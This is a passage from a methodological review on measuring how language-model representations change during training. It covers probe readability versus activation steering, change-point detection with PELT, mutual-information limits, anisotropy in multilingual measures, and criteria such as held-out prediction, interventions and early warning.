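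The study concludes that models become readable before they become steerable, but this is only partly an empirical finding. The probe had already reached its ceiling at the first checkpoint, so no result could have shown steering to come first. Xun fixed two tests of onset in advance, and both were indeterminate. The first found no clear relationship between onset and model size (slope 0.24, 95% interval −0.60 to 0.87). The second looked for a consistent trend over training, but only three of the six sizes showed one. Xun's explanation, which is sensible but came after the results, is that no single onset can describe three quantities that develop at different speeds.

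The size of the edit also makes it harder to interpret cases where the edit had no effect. In the main experiment, Xun always added a vector of length 1. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the typical size of the activations along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16 during training, so the same edit was about 26 times the usual size at the start and less than half of it at the end. Some of the early harm could come from such large edits pushing the activations far outside their normal range. Xun also tested other strengths. Where the main experiment found no effect, changing the strength made little difference, which is evidence against the edit being too weak.

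Measurement noise is a further problem in the largest models. The median absolute effect of an edit along a random direction grew from 0.004 in the smallest model to 0.033 in the largest, while no edit along a probe's direction changed the answer score by more than 0.016. Under the study's rule, an effect smaller than this noise is unresolved, so the results for the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, including the positive effect at step 8,000, could reflect either no effect or a small one.

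Xun attributes the weak effects to a readout that does not use information the model represents more and more strongly. The main evidence is that activations along the probe's direction grew by factors of 2 to 57. But growth in every direction would produce the same result, and OLMo-2 shows how much the overall size of activations can change. Dividing by the layer's typical activation size, as Reblitz-Richardson did, would show whether activations along the probe's direction grew relative to the rest.

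A smaller test on two OLMo-2 models gave results in the same direction, which Xun rates as weak support. Xun also found that in one public copy of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, files labelled as different early checkpoints contained identical weights, so any measure would wrongly show no change between them. Computing and comparing a short fingerprint of each file revealed the problem with little effort.

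### When steering works

Qian and colleagues obtained much larger effects by steering with vectors from intermediate checkpoints. They took Amber's checkpoint from halfway through training and subtracted its average activation on negative examples from its average on positive ones. They then added the difference to the activations of AmberChat, a fine-tuned version of the finished model, as it wrote answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, a combined score for truthful and informative answers rose from 37% to 68%. A vector from AmberChat itself raised it to 66%. The halfway vector also lowered accuracy on a test of stereotypes from 54% to 50%.

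These results do not contradict Xun's, because Qian and colleagues searched for a good layer and strength, while Xun used one rule throughout. Qian and colleagues also changed a finished model, so their experiment does not show that the halfway checkpoint itself used the direction.

The directions differ too. Suppose the label $y$ is 1 or −1, $m$ is random noise with an average of zero, and two activations are

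$$h_1 = y + 10m, \qquad h_2 = m$$

A linear probe can recover the label exactly from $h_1 - 10h_2$, so its direction is $(1,-10)$. The class averages differ only in $h_1$, so their difference points along $(1,0)$, 84° from the probe's direction. If later layers read the label from $h_1$, a step of length 1 along the difference between averages changes $h_1$ by 1, but a step of the same length along the probe's direction changes it by only 0.1. A probe needs to cancel noise to classify well, and the direction that best cancels noise can be a poor one for changing the model's answer.

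### Which parts of a representation matter

Instead of adding a direction, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, removed as much of a representation as they could while preserving a chosen target. They used eight checkpoints of each of seven models, including three small Pythia models, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo and three models that fill in missing words. At each of six layers, the procedure was:

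1. Break the activation vectors into components, using one of four standard mathematical methods.
2. Give each component a weight between 0 and 1. Choose the weights that best preserve the target, with a penalty on their sum so that unneeded components shrink towards 0.
3. Rebuild the activations from the weighted components and run the rest of the model on new text.
4. Measure how far the predictions have moved from the original ones.

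The team chose the weights separately for three targets at the same checkpoint. The first is the activation vector itself. The second is the prediction that a trained linear map and the model's own output layer can make from it, which tests what is easy to decode. The third is the prediction that the model's remaining layers actually make. For the second and third, the loss is the KL divergence from the original predictions. The medians over the seven models are:

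| Target | Share of components kept | KL divergence relative to the original loss | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 73.0% | 0.009 | 0.215 |
| Decodable prediction | 83.4% | 0.014 | 0.270 |
| Model's own prediction | 6.6% | 0.020 | 0.959 |

Replacing every vector with the average vector gives a reconstruction error of 1. The weights that preserve the model's own prediction therefore rebuild the activations very poorly, yet the predictions hardly change. To explain this, Bernas and colleagues use Fisher information with respect to the activations instead of the weights. Along a single direction, the divergence is again about half the Fisher information times the squared error.

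Suppose the error is 3 along a direction with a Fisher information of 0.001 and 0.1 along a direction with a Fisher information of 10. The first direction accounts for 99.9% of the squared error but adds only 0.0045 nats of divergence, while the second adds 0.05. Reconstruction loss penalises both errors by their squared size, so minimising it keeps components that barely affect the later layers.

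The gap between 73% and 6.6% depends on the penalty, because the same penalty was applied to losses with different scales. If dropping a component raises the reconstruction loss by 0.01 and the divergence by 0.0005, a penalty of 0.001 keeps the component under the reconstruction loss but removes it under the divergence. The smallest selection also damaged the predictions most, so a fairer comparison would adjust the penalties until the damage was equal. The contrast between 83.4% and 6.6% is somewhat more convincing because both targets use KL divergence, and it fits the other evidence that models encode more than they use.

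Removing components did more damage at later checkpoints for all three targets in the Pythia models and OLMo, but less for all three in the smaller EuroBERT, which has 210 million parameters. The team measured the damage with the same divergence each time, so agreement between the targets is weaker evidence than it would be with different measures. A model whose predictions became more sensitive to any edit during training would show rising damage whatever the target. The team also didn't estimate when any component first becomes necessary.

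The study's entropy-based count of directions, closely related to effective rank, was lower at the final checkpoint than at the earliest one in 36 of 42 combinations of model and layer. Comparing only these two checkpoints cannot show the fall, rise and fall that Li and colleagues found between them. The study also used gradients to judge which components had the greatest effect on the loss. When the same number of components was kept, choosing those with the largest activations captured slightly more of this sensitivity than the learned selection did. Activation size is therefore a better guide to function than the reconstruction errors alone suggest, at least for next-token prediction.

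### Attention to syntax before grammatical judgement

Measurements alone can show which change came first, but not whether the later change depends on the earlier one. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, tested this by altering training. They studied BERT, whose loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000 in each of three runs with different random seeds.

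Their internal measure was whether attention heads link words that are grammatically related, such as an adjective and its noun. For each type of relation, they chose the best head and took the word with the strongest attention link as its guess. The proportion of correct guesses is the model's attachment score. Their behavioural measure was BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives a higher score to a grammatical sentence than to a similar ungrammatical one. They dated the break in each curve $f$ by finding the step $t$ where its slope increased most:

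$$\arg\max_t\ \big[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)\big]-\big[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)\big]$$

The attachment score jumped at the start of the steep fall in loss and then levelled off. Accuracy on BLiMP turned sharply upwards later in the same fall, so the loss curve alone does not separate the two changes.

The team also estimated how many dimensions the representations locally occupy, from the ratio of each point's distances to its second-nearest and nearest neighbours. In one dimension the second-nearest neighbour is typically twice as far away as the nearest, and in ten dimensions only 7% further. The estimated dimension fell for most of training but rose between the two breaks. The team could detect this rise without grammatical labels, but the loss already showed that something happened in this interval, and they needed the attachment score and BLiMP to find out what.

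To test whether grammatical judgement depends on the attention pattern, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewarded or penalised attention between related words. After 100,000 steps, the results were:

| Training | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 74% |
| Attention to related words rewarded | 2.39 | 74% |
| Attention to related words penalised | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% |

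Penalising the pattern prevented the break in BLiMP. The model's generally worse performance does not fully explain this, because rewarding the pattern raised the loss even more without lowering BLiMP accuracy. The penalty may still have disrupted other uses of attention between the same words. Surprisingly, a brief early penalty (last row) slightly improved the model, but this advantage faded with longer training.

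Among normal runs with different seeds, models with higher attachment scores did not tend to perform better. This is compatible with the intervention's result if a model needs some attention to syntax but gains nothing from more. Correlating scores with performance across finished models alone would not have revealed that performance depends on this attention.

These results come from an older type of model. In more recent work on Pythia, He and colleagues also found that grammatical information becomes readable before the model answers correctly, but they attribute part of the delay to the readout. The mechanism may therefore differ even though the order is the same.

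### Conflicts and different questions

The studies date changes in different ways, and some date none:

| Instruments | Questions they answer | Stage dated | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe and HSIC on Amber (Qian and colleagues) | Can a linear classifier read the label? How closely do similarities in two layers match? | accuracy rises early; both HSIC phases precede the first public checkpoint | not testable, because the runs differ |
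| Probe accuracy and noise tolerance on OLMo-2 (Reblitz-Richardson) | Can a linear classifier read the label? How far apart are the classes? | accuracy levels off by step 4,000; no clear later stage after rescaling | mostly an effect of activation size |
| Probe, answer preference and steering on Pythia (Xun) | Is the target readable? Does the answer reflect it? Does the probe's direction change the answer? | readable by step 1,000; answers improve over most of training; no date for steering | different questions |
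| Three selections of components in seven models (Bernas and colleagues) | What rebuilds the activations, what keeps them decodable, and what preserves the predictions? | none | different questions, but the penalty affects the size of the gap |
| Attention and grammar tests on BERT (Chen and colleagues) | Do heads link related words? Does the model prefer grammatical sentences? | near step 20,000, then later in the fall that ends near step 30,000 | different questions, with evidence of dependence |

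Early Pythia checkpoints produced both a probe score of 0.99 and answers no better than chance, so these results do not conflict. The delay before the answers improve also varies with the task. The 1-billion-parameter Pythia chose the right verb more than 90% of the time by about step 2,000 in Bayazit and colleagues' tests, but the same size of model had barely improved on chance by step 16,000 on Xun's tasks. Singular and plural verbs are probably more common in ordinary text than Xun's artificial answer formats, which may explain the difference.

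The raw and rescaled noise curves are both correct, but they support incompatible claims about what happened after step 4,000. If representations had become less robust relative to their size, the rescaled curve would have fallen too. It did not, so the claim of a late stage in robustness fails for this run. The apparent compression in the re-run of Amber's early training needs the same check before anyone can treat it as a loss of information.

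It is still unclear whether a direction that is good for reading is also good for steering. Xun's results suggest that it usually is not, while Qian and colleagues found that checkpoints with higher probe accuracy also tended to give better steering vectors. But accuracy and steering could both improve with training time for separate reasons, and the steering vectors were not the probes' own directions. A direct test would compare steering with the probe's direction and steering with the difference between class averages on the same series of checkpoints, scaling each vector to the typical size of the layer's activations.

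## When a measure is worth its complexity

A bend in a curve is weak evidence by itself. In OLMo-2, what had looked like a late stage of training disappeared when the activations were rescaled. Before relying on a new measure, a researcher should check that the estimate is sound and that the change it shows is real, affects how the model works, and comes early enough to serve as a warning. The measure should also predict something that simpler ones don't, including the loss curve and an ordinary probe, which take little effort, and the result should be worth the extra work.

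### Finding a change point

Anyone who looks for a boundary by eye will usually find one. A change-point method applies a fixed rule instead. PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time), which Killick and colleagues published in 2012, divides a series into segments and charges a penalty $\kappa$ for every boundary. If the cost of a segment is the squared distance of its values from their average, PELT minimises

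$$\sum_{\text{segments}}\ \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{segment}}(y_i-\bar y_{\text{segment}})^2 + \kappa\times(\text{number of boundaries})$$

The series 2, 3, 2, 7, 8, 7 has a squared error of 38.8 around its mean when treated as a single segment. A boundary after the third value lowers the total error around the segment means to 1.3, so the method accepts the boundary if the penalty per boundary, $\kappa$, is below 37.5. A second boundary would lower the error by less than 0.2.

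PELT works from left to right. For each point $t$ it finds the lowest cost of the series so far by trying every position $s$ for the last boundary:

$$F(t)=\min_{s<t}\big[F(s)+C(s+1,t)+\kappa\big]$$

Here $C(s+1,t)$ is the cost of one segment from $s+1$ to $t$, and $F(0)=-\kappa$, so the first segment carries no penalty. Once $F(s)+C(s+1,t)$ is at least $F(t)$, position $s$ can never again be a better last boundary than $t$, so PELT drops it. This pruning saves time on long series, but with 20 checkpoints it makes no practical difference, and the choice of $\kappa$ matters far more.

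Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, applied PELT to a measure of how abruptly information becomes readable between one layer and the next. The idea comes from global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when it crosses a threshold and suddenly reaches the whole brain. To compute the index, Rahbar trained a linear probe at every layer $\ell$ and fitted an S-shaped curve to the accuracies:

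$$\text{accuracy}(\ell)=y_{\min}+\frac{y_{\max}-y_{\min}}{1+e^{-\beta(\ell-\ell_0)}}$$

The index is the steepness $\beta$. Across 19 checkpoints of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, PELT found a boundary at step 256. The index averaged 39.6 before that step and 66.0 after it. Rahbar had predicted a jump at about step 2,000, when induction heads form. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, PELT found no boundary, even though the index reached about 291 between steps 256 and 1,000 and was near zero from step 4,000.

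A simpler possible explanation for the smaller model's date is that step 256 is the middle checkpoint. The 19 checkpoints were step 0, the powers of two up to 512, 1,000 and its doublings up to 64,000, and 143,000. A method that compares averages puts its boundary in the middle of any steady rise. For example, if a series rises by 1 at each of 19 checkpoints, any penalty from 80 to 427 produces exactly one boundary, next to the tenth point. The two averages therefore cannot distinguish a jump at step 256 from a gradual rise over the whole series.

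A null comparison could test whether a boundary is credible. The researcher fits a smooth trend to the series, adds noise that resembles the observed scatter, including any similarity between neighbouring checkpoints, and runs the same method on thousands of these artificial series. The boundary is credible if few of them produce one that improves the fit as much. Rahbar's main text reports neither this comparison nor the penalty. Without the penalty, it is also hard to explain why PELT placed a boundary at a rise from 40 to 66 in one model but not at a collapse from 291 in the other.

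### Seeds, spacing and the time axis

The most direct check is to repeat the analysis on runs with different seeds and see whether the boundary at step 256 recurs. The PolyPythias suite has ten runs of the 410-million-parameter Pythia, so this would not require training a new model. The two runs with loss spikes would also show how the index responds to a disturbance.

The next check is to remove every second checkpoint and see whether the boundary moves by more than the new gap. Comparing linear and logarithmic spacing is also useful, because each misses detail in a different part of training. With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, step 256 falls between the first two points. With Rahbar's spacing, the last 79,000 steps, more than half of training, fall between the last two. The axis also changes how a curve looks. A quantity that grows by the same amount with each doubling of the step appears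 to jump early on a linear axis, while one that grows by the same amount per step appears to accelerate late on a logarithmic axis.

Wide gaps between checkpoints can make any change look abrupt. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) describes phase transitions in how far BLOOM, a family of multilingual models, shares representations between languages. In the 1.1-billion-parameter model, one score rose from 0.13 to 0.79 between steps 10,000 and 100,000, and a second score rose with it. But the study had only 30 BLOOM checkpoints across five model sizes, about six each, so the rise could have taken 100 steps or 90,000.

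Fixing the criteria in advance also prevents false boundaries that come from choosing whichever threshold works. Before extending the analysis of category structure to OLMo-2, Abrahao required one measure of how tightly categories cluster to end at 1.3 times its early minimum or higher. The curve had the expected shape, but the ratio was only 1.21, so Abrahao counted the result as a failure.

### Faulty checkpoint files

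A boundary can also come from the checkpoint files. Abrahao tried to load eight checkpoints of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia by their revision tags, the labels that identify versions in a public repository, but received the final model every time. The software gave no error message, and Abrahao noticed the problem only because the curve was flat.

The duplicate files that Xun found in a public copy of the same model are a separate problem. A user later reported that the weights for steps 0 to 6,300 were identical. An independent audit traced five generations of copies and found the original series intact.

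The second fault is more dangerous for anyone looking for stages. If all the files up to step 6,300 are the same, every measure will be flat over that range and may jump at the first correct file. Abrahao checked that the curves from the older Pythia data were not constant. This check would catch a series made up entirely of copies of the final model, but not one with a block of duplicates.

Comparing fingerprints of the files catches both faults. The comparison should include related models, because Xun describes some of the faulty files as copies from the Pythia series trained on deduplicated text. Fingerprints can't detect two checkpoints with swapped labels, so the researcher should also compute the loss of each checkpoint on a fixed text and look for values out of order.

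### Sample size and the limit on lower bounds

A change that recurs in every run can still come from the estimator. The researcher should recompute the curve with half and twice as much text, activations projected onto fewer dimensions, different bins or similarity functions, and rescaled activations. The values may differ, but the curve should still move in the same direction and the boundary should stay in the same place. Conklin and colleagues did part of this when they halved the number of anchors and switched texts.

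*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves a limit on lower bounds for mutual information that hold with high probability whatever the distribution. Such a bound, computed from $N$ samples, cannot be larger than a value that grows as $\ln N$, so the number of samples needed to guarantee a given amount of mutual information grows at least exponentially with that amount.

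This is because a sample without repeats gives little information about how many values are possible. If someone draws 10,000 times from 100 million equally likely values, there is a 61% chance that no value comes up twice. The entropy of this distribution is 26.6 bits, which is also the upper limit on the mutual information between the drawn value and any other variable. An estimator that gave 40 bits whenever a sample had no repeats would be wrong most of the time for this distribution, so it can't offer the guarantee.

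This limit does not affect a probe for part-of-speech tags, because the tags have less than 4 bits of entropy. It does rule out any guaranteed estimate of how much a representation retains about a whole passage. At 3 bits per token, a 512-token passage has about 1,500 bits of entropy, and guaranteeing a bound that large would take on the order of $2^{750}$ samples. Estimates without a guarantee can still be useful for comparing checkpoints, but only if their errors stay similar throughout training, which the researcher has to check separately.

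### Controls for the estimate

Rahbar repeated the analysis of 11 finished models with shuffled labels, which should remove any information about the labels. The average index fell from 113.1 to 11.8, and in six models it fell to exactly 0, so the index does not come from probes memorising arbitrary labels. But shuffling flattens the accuracy curve, so this control only tests whether accuracy rises across the layers. Applying the fit to artificial curves with a known slope and realistic noise would better test whether $\beta$ correctly measures how steeply accuracy rises.

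That control would probably reveal a problem. The S-shaped curve completes the middle 80% of its rise over a depth of $4.39/\beta$. If depth is counted in layers, as in the index's formal definition, this width is 0.11 layers before step 256 and 0.07 layers after it. Probes exist only at whole layers, so the data could not distinguish these widths. If the fit instead used depth as a fraction of the network, as the plots do, the widths would be 2.7 and 1.6 of the model's 24 layers, which the probes could measure only coarsely.

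Extreme fits add to the uncertainty. Rahbar capped $\beta$ at 300, and 23% of the fits for finished models reached the cap. If a checkpoint's value is an average over seven tasks, one fit that moves from 50 to 300 raises the average by about 36, which is more than the whole reported change.

Another control is to compare the measure on trained and untrained models. The share of variance between categories distinguishes them, since Abrahao found about ten times less category structure in untrained models. True mutual information does not, because random weights already preserve the input.

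A control can also be too easy to pass. Points spread evenly along a line have no clusters, but an algorithm told to find two will cut the line in the middle, and 75% of the variance will lie between the halves. If the researcher instead assigns the points to two groups at random, almost none of the variance lies between the groups. This comparison makes the clusters look real because random assignment removes both any structure in the data and the algorithm's freedom to choose the groups.

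Abrahao found this error in earlier work, including a previous version of the same paper. Categories of tokens had seemed hundreds of times better separated than random groups. Abrahao generated random points from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the real data and ran the same clustering algorithm on them. The separation in the real data was only 1.1 to 1.75 times as large as in the random points. This comparison is strict because the covariance partly reflects the categories, so the true excess may be larger.

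The previous version had also relied on a number that arithmetic fixes in advance. If $K$ vectors have an average of zero and equal lengths, the average cosine between pairs is always

$$-\frac{1}{K-1}$$

For ten categories this is −0.11, whatever the model has learned. Researchers had treated values close to −0.11 as evidence of an ideal arrangement. Computing a measure on random vectors before applying it to a model would expose this kind of error within minutes.

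### When a few directions hide the rest

Holmström and colleagues tested four measures of how far multilingual models share representations between languages. Their comparison shows how a measure can fail because of anisotropy, the tendency of representations to point in similar directions and vary mostly along a few axes. One of the four measures keeps only the directions that account for 98% of the variance and fits a separate mixture of normal distributions to each language. Its score is the proportion of tokens that fit another language's mixture better than their own.

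In every model with a high score, the 98% cut kept only two directions at the layer with the peak score. Linear probes for a token's language performed at chance in those two directions but reached 96–99% accuracy in the discarded ones, so the models did separate the languages in a way that the measure did not detect.

A comparison with shuffled labels should have raised doubts about the score. The test used ten languages with equal numbers of tokens. If the ten mixtures differed only by noise, a token's own language would fit best one time in ten. The score would then be 0.90, assuming that a better fit in any other language counts, as the definition suggests. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 has exactly this score.

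The same measure failed in the opposite direction for XGLM, another multilingual family, whose variance is spread over thousands of directions. The 4.5-billion-parameter XGLM scored 0.03, the same as a mostly English model, although it was much better at applying what it learned in English to other languages. Holmström and colleagues recommend publishing any such score with the number of directions needed to account for 98% of the variance and the average cosine between random vectors. Both take little computation at each checkpoint.

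### Prediction on held-out runs

Most quantities change steadily during training, so most of them correlate with performance. What matters is how much a measure adds once the researcher knows the loss. Suppose a measure has a correlation of 0.80 with later accuracy, the loss (with its sign reversed) has a correlation of 0.90 with later accuracy, and the two have a correlation of 0.85 with each other. The partial correlation, which removes what the loss explains, is

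$$\frac{0.80-0.85\times0.90}{\sqrt{(1-0.85^2)(1-0.90^2)}}=0.15$$

A stricter test uses new runs:

1. Collect runs that differ in seed, size or training settings.
2. At a fixed step, record the loss, the norm of the weights, the accuracy of a simple probe, and the new measure.
3. On some of the runs, fit one model that predicts a later outcome from the first three quantities, and another that also uses the new measure.
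4. Compare their errors on the remaining runs.

The training and test sets have to contain different runs. Neighbouring checkpoints of one run have nearly the same weights, so a random split of checkpoints would put near-copies of the test cases into the training set. The 50 PolyPythias runs would be enough for a first attempt, though they cover only five model sizes.

None of the studies in the earlier sections ran this test in full. Holmström and colleagues came closer than most, using 21 finished models from five families. They fine-tuned each model on English data for five tasks, tested it in other languages, and correlated the results with the four measures:

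| What the measure compares | Correlation with transfer | After adjusting for model size | p-value within families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a token's nearest neighbours include other languages | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.014 |
| Whether individual neurons respond alike to translations | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| Whether tokens fit another language's mixture better | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.056 |
| Whether similarities between sentences match across languages | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.93 |

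For the last column, the team shuffled the transfer scores only within each model family. The first two measures look almost equally good until this step. The neuron measure mainly distinguishes between families, so it might reflect their training data. The neighbour measure also works within families, although the team concedes that it is the closest in form to what transfer requires. All 21 models had finished training, so the results don't show that either measure could predict how a run will develop.

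A measure and its target can also be linked because the researcher calculates both from the same weights. Abrahao found that categories of tokens in which context provides more information about the choice of token also have token averages that lie further apart. This held in all 16 combinations of model and grouping, but the information estimate came from the model's own predictions. Abrahao therefore used the estimate from one model to predict the spread in another. The correlation was positive for all 12 ordered pairs of models, with a median of 0.76. Replacing the predictions with counts from the text gave a similar result. The relationship is therefore not specific to one model's geometry, though the models all learned from similar language.

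### Interventions

Even a measure that predicts well may only accompany the change that matters. To test whether the measured change itself has an effect, the researcher has to alter it during training. One way is to add the measure $M$ to the loss:

$$L_{\text{new}} = L+\mu M$$

A positive $\mu$ holds the measure down, a negative $\mu$ pushes it up, and a run with $\mu=0$ is the baseline. Any penalty can make a model worse, so a second control run should use an unrelated penalty that raises the loss by the same amount. Chen and colleagues used nearly this design when they rewarded and penalised BERT's attention between grammatically related words.

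The method requires a measure that gradient descent can change. Soft entropy qualifies because, according to Conklin and colleagues, it is differentiable, so a small change in the weights changes the estimate smoothly. A researcher could therefore train a model that cannot compress its information about the current token and check whether its benchmark scores fall. Effective rank would also work, but counts from hard bins would not, because they stay constant until a value crosses a bin boundary.

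Abrahao's work includes a prediction that needs an intervention of a different kind. Weight decay penalises the squared length of every token's row $w_c$ in the readout. For categories $k$ with $|S_k|$ tokens each, the total splits into

$$\sum_c\|w_c\|^2=\sum_k|S_k|\,\|\bar w_k\|^2+\sum_c\|w_c-\bar w_{k(c)}\|^2$$

where $\bar w_k$ is the average row in category $k$. For example, if a category has two rows with the single entries 3 and 5, the left side is 34 and the right side is $2\times16+2$. The average row of a category with many distinct tokens therefore carries a larger penalty and should end up shorter. Abrahao found this pattern in all 24 combinations of model, data and grouping.

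That is good evidence for the pattern but not for its cause. The optimiser that trained these models, AdamW, adjusts the step size separately for each weight, which might produce the same pattern. Training without weight decay would settle the matter, but Abrahao acknowledges that nobody has done this yet. Similarly, Holmström and colleagues find that models with strongly shared representations also concentrate most of their variance in two directions, but it is unknown whether the concentration causes the sharing. They propose testing this by training with an optimiser that reduces anisotropy.

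The usual intervention on a finished checkpoint is to edit activations and compare the effect with that of random edits of the same size. A null result applies only to the edit tested. Xun argues that adding the probe's direction is the simplest possible test of whether a readable direction can steer the model, so its failure counts against the assumption that it can, but not against steering in general. When a measure describes a whole layer, as effective rank does, an edit that changes it will usually change many other things too, so interventions during training are more informative.

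### Warning before behaviour changes

Developers could use a measure that changes before the model's behaviour does to decide when to test the model more closely. To find out whether a measure gives such early warning, the researcher has to choose the behaviour, the rule for raising an alarm and the runs for testing the rule in advance. The rule may use only checkpoints up to the current step. The results should include how early the alarms came, how often they were false and how many changes the rule missed.

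Rahbar's boundary at step 256 precedes the formation of induction heads by about 1,700 steps, or 3.7 billion tokens, but PELT placed it there after seeing all 19 checkpoints, up to the end of training. At step 256 itself, there would have been only one point after the supposed change. The 1.4-billion-parameter model presumably formed induction heads too, as did most of the Pythia models that Tigges and colleagues examined, but no boundary preceded them, so the index would have given no warning.

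A rule with a 5% chance of a false alarm at each checkpoint will produce about eight false alarms over Pythia's 154 checkpoints. Some of these are bound to come shortly before a new ability appears. A fair comparison is to place the same number of alarms at random steps and count how often they come as close to one.

A warning can also come too early to be useful. A developer could have learned from the early success of Xun's probes that the answers might change, but not when. The synergy seen before grokking is more promising because it rises and peaks during training, but so far the evidence comes from small arithmetic networks and a few settings.

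### Compute, settings and interpretation

Finally, a measure should be compared with the best simple alternative. Rahbar's full protocol uses seven tasks and six levels of input noise. A 24-layer model therefore requires 1,008 probe accuracies per checkpoint, or more than 19,000 across 19 checkpoints. These accuracies can show which properties become readable, in which layers and when. The index reduces them to one number per checkpoint, so to be worth its complexity it would have to reveal something that a plot of the accuracies does not.

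A measure that takes more compute is sometimes worth using. Of the four measures Holmström and colleagues compare, the neighbour measure takes the most compute. With 10,000 tokens from each of ten languages, a simple search compares about 5 billion pairs of vectors per layer. The neuron measure takes less compute and ranks different model families almost as well. But for models within one family, which are more like checkpoints, only the neighbour measure has a statistically clear relationship with transfer.

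Interventions require additional compute. Xun's 192 combinations of model, checkpoint and task took about 240 hours on a machine with two A100 processors, or about 75 minutes each. That is practical for a handful of checkpoints but not for testing every measure at every step.

Each added setting makes a measure easier to tune toward a desired result. Five settings with three reasonable values each give 243 versions of a measure, and someone who tries enough of them will find one that puts a boundary in a convenient place. A study should therefore choose the settings on one run, keep them for the others, and report how many combinations the team tried.

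A measure is also harder to justify if readers can't tell what a change in it means. A fall of 0.1 bits in the loss means the same thing for any model with the same tokens, but a fall of 10 in the effective rank might mean that the model has discarded information, reused directions for rare tokens, or enlarged one direction that its answers barely depend on. If every result needs a second experiment to interpret it, that experiment should count as part of the measure's complexity.

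### Whole-model and task-specific measures

Measures such as effective rank and soft entropy require neither labels nor a circuit chosen beforehand, so they can respond to changes that no one thought to test for. Researchers can also use them to compare models that have no known components in common. Conklin and colleagues go further and argue that complex distributed systems are not best understood through their parts, so a theory of training should describe the whole model's representations.

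I find the practical argument for a whole-model measure stronger than the theoretical one. Such a measure doesn't require researchers to name a skill in advance, but it doesn't necessarily capture everything the model does. Soft entropy still depends on what researchers choose to group the vectors by, and averaging over layers can hide opposite changes in two of them.

Task-specific measures, by contrast, leave little doubt about what has improved. If a model's accuracy at choosing between "is" and "are" rises from 50% to 95%, patching can then show which components are responsible. Holmström and colleagues similarly say that a single score is suitable for comparing how much different models share between languages, but that explaining how they do it requires studying the mechanism.

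The two kinds of measure work best in sequence. Crosscoders, for instance, are practical for only two or three checkpoints at a time, so a researcher has to choose which ones. The researcher could first apply a low-compute whole-model measure to all 154 Pythia checkpoints, select the intervals with the largest changes that remain after the controls, and run the compute-intensive methods there. This is worthwhile only if it selects intervals that the researcher would not have chosen from the loss curve.

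### The six families compared

The table applies the tests to the measures from the earlier sections. A dash means that none of the studies discussed so far ran that test. "Indirect" means that an experiment changed something related to the measured quantity, but not the quantity itself.

| Measure | Real change | Sound estimate | Adds to simpler measures | Intervention | Early warning | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
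| Codelength of probes | partly: several seeds, no null for boundaries | mostly: passes controls with random tags and weights | – | indirect: removing linguistic properties from BERT | – | low, but needs labels |
| Mutual information | weak: one run per model size | mixed: stable across texts, but depends on the estimator | partly: correlates with benchmark scores of finished models | indirect: reweighting layers in one small model | – | moderate, no labels |
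| Spectral entropy | partly: similar phases in several sizes, one run each | mixed: a few large directions can dominate | weak: hard to separate from training time | indirect: removing the ten largest directions did no harm on one task | – | low, no labels |
| Synergy | partly: five seeds in an arithmetic network, one language model | weak: depends on definitions and assumed distributions | – | indirect: removing synergistic heads, without matching layers | partly: peaks before grokking in a few settings | high, hard to interpret |
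| Output divergence | good for early phases: five seeds | good: exact for a given context and pair of models | – | – | – | low, but does not locate the change |
| Complexity of the weights | partly: five seeds in small transformers, no null | mixed: unverified in large transformers, sensitive to settings | partly: boundaries absent from the loss in one small model | – | – | high, many settings |

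Some of the dashes are easier to fill than others. Adding codelength or output divergence to a prediction on held-out PolyPythias runs would need no new training. Adding the complexity of the weights would take far more computation, because estimating it takes thousands of gradients per checkpoint. An early-warning test of output divergence makes sense only if the divergence is measured on ordinary text and the behaviour on a separate task. Otherwise both are computed from the same predictions, and one cannot change before the other.
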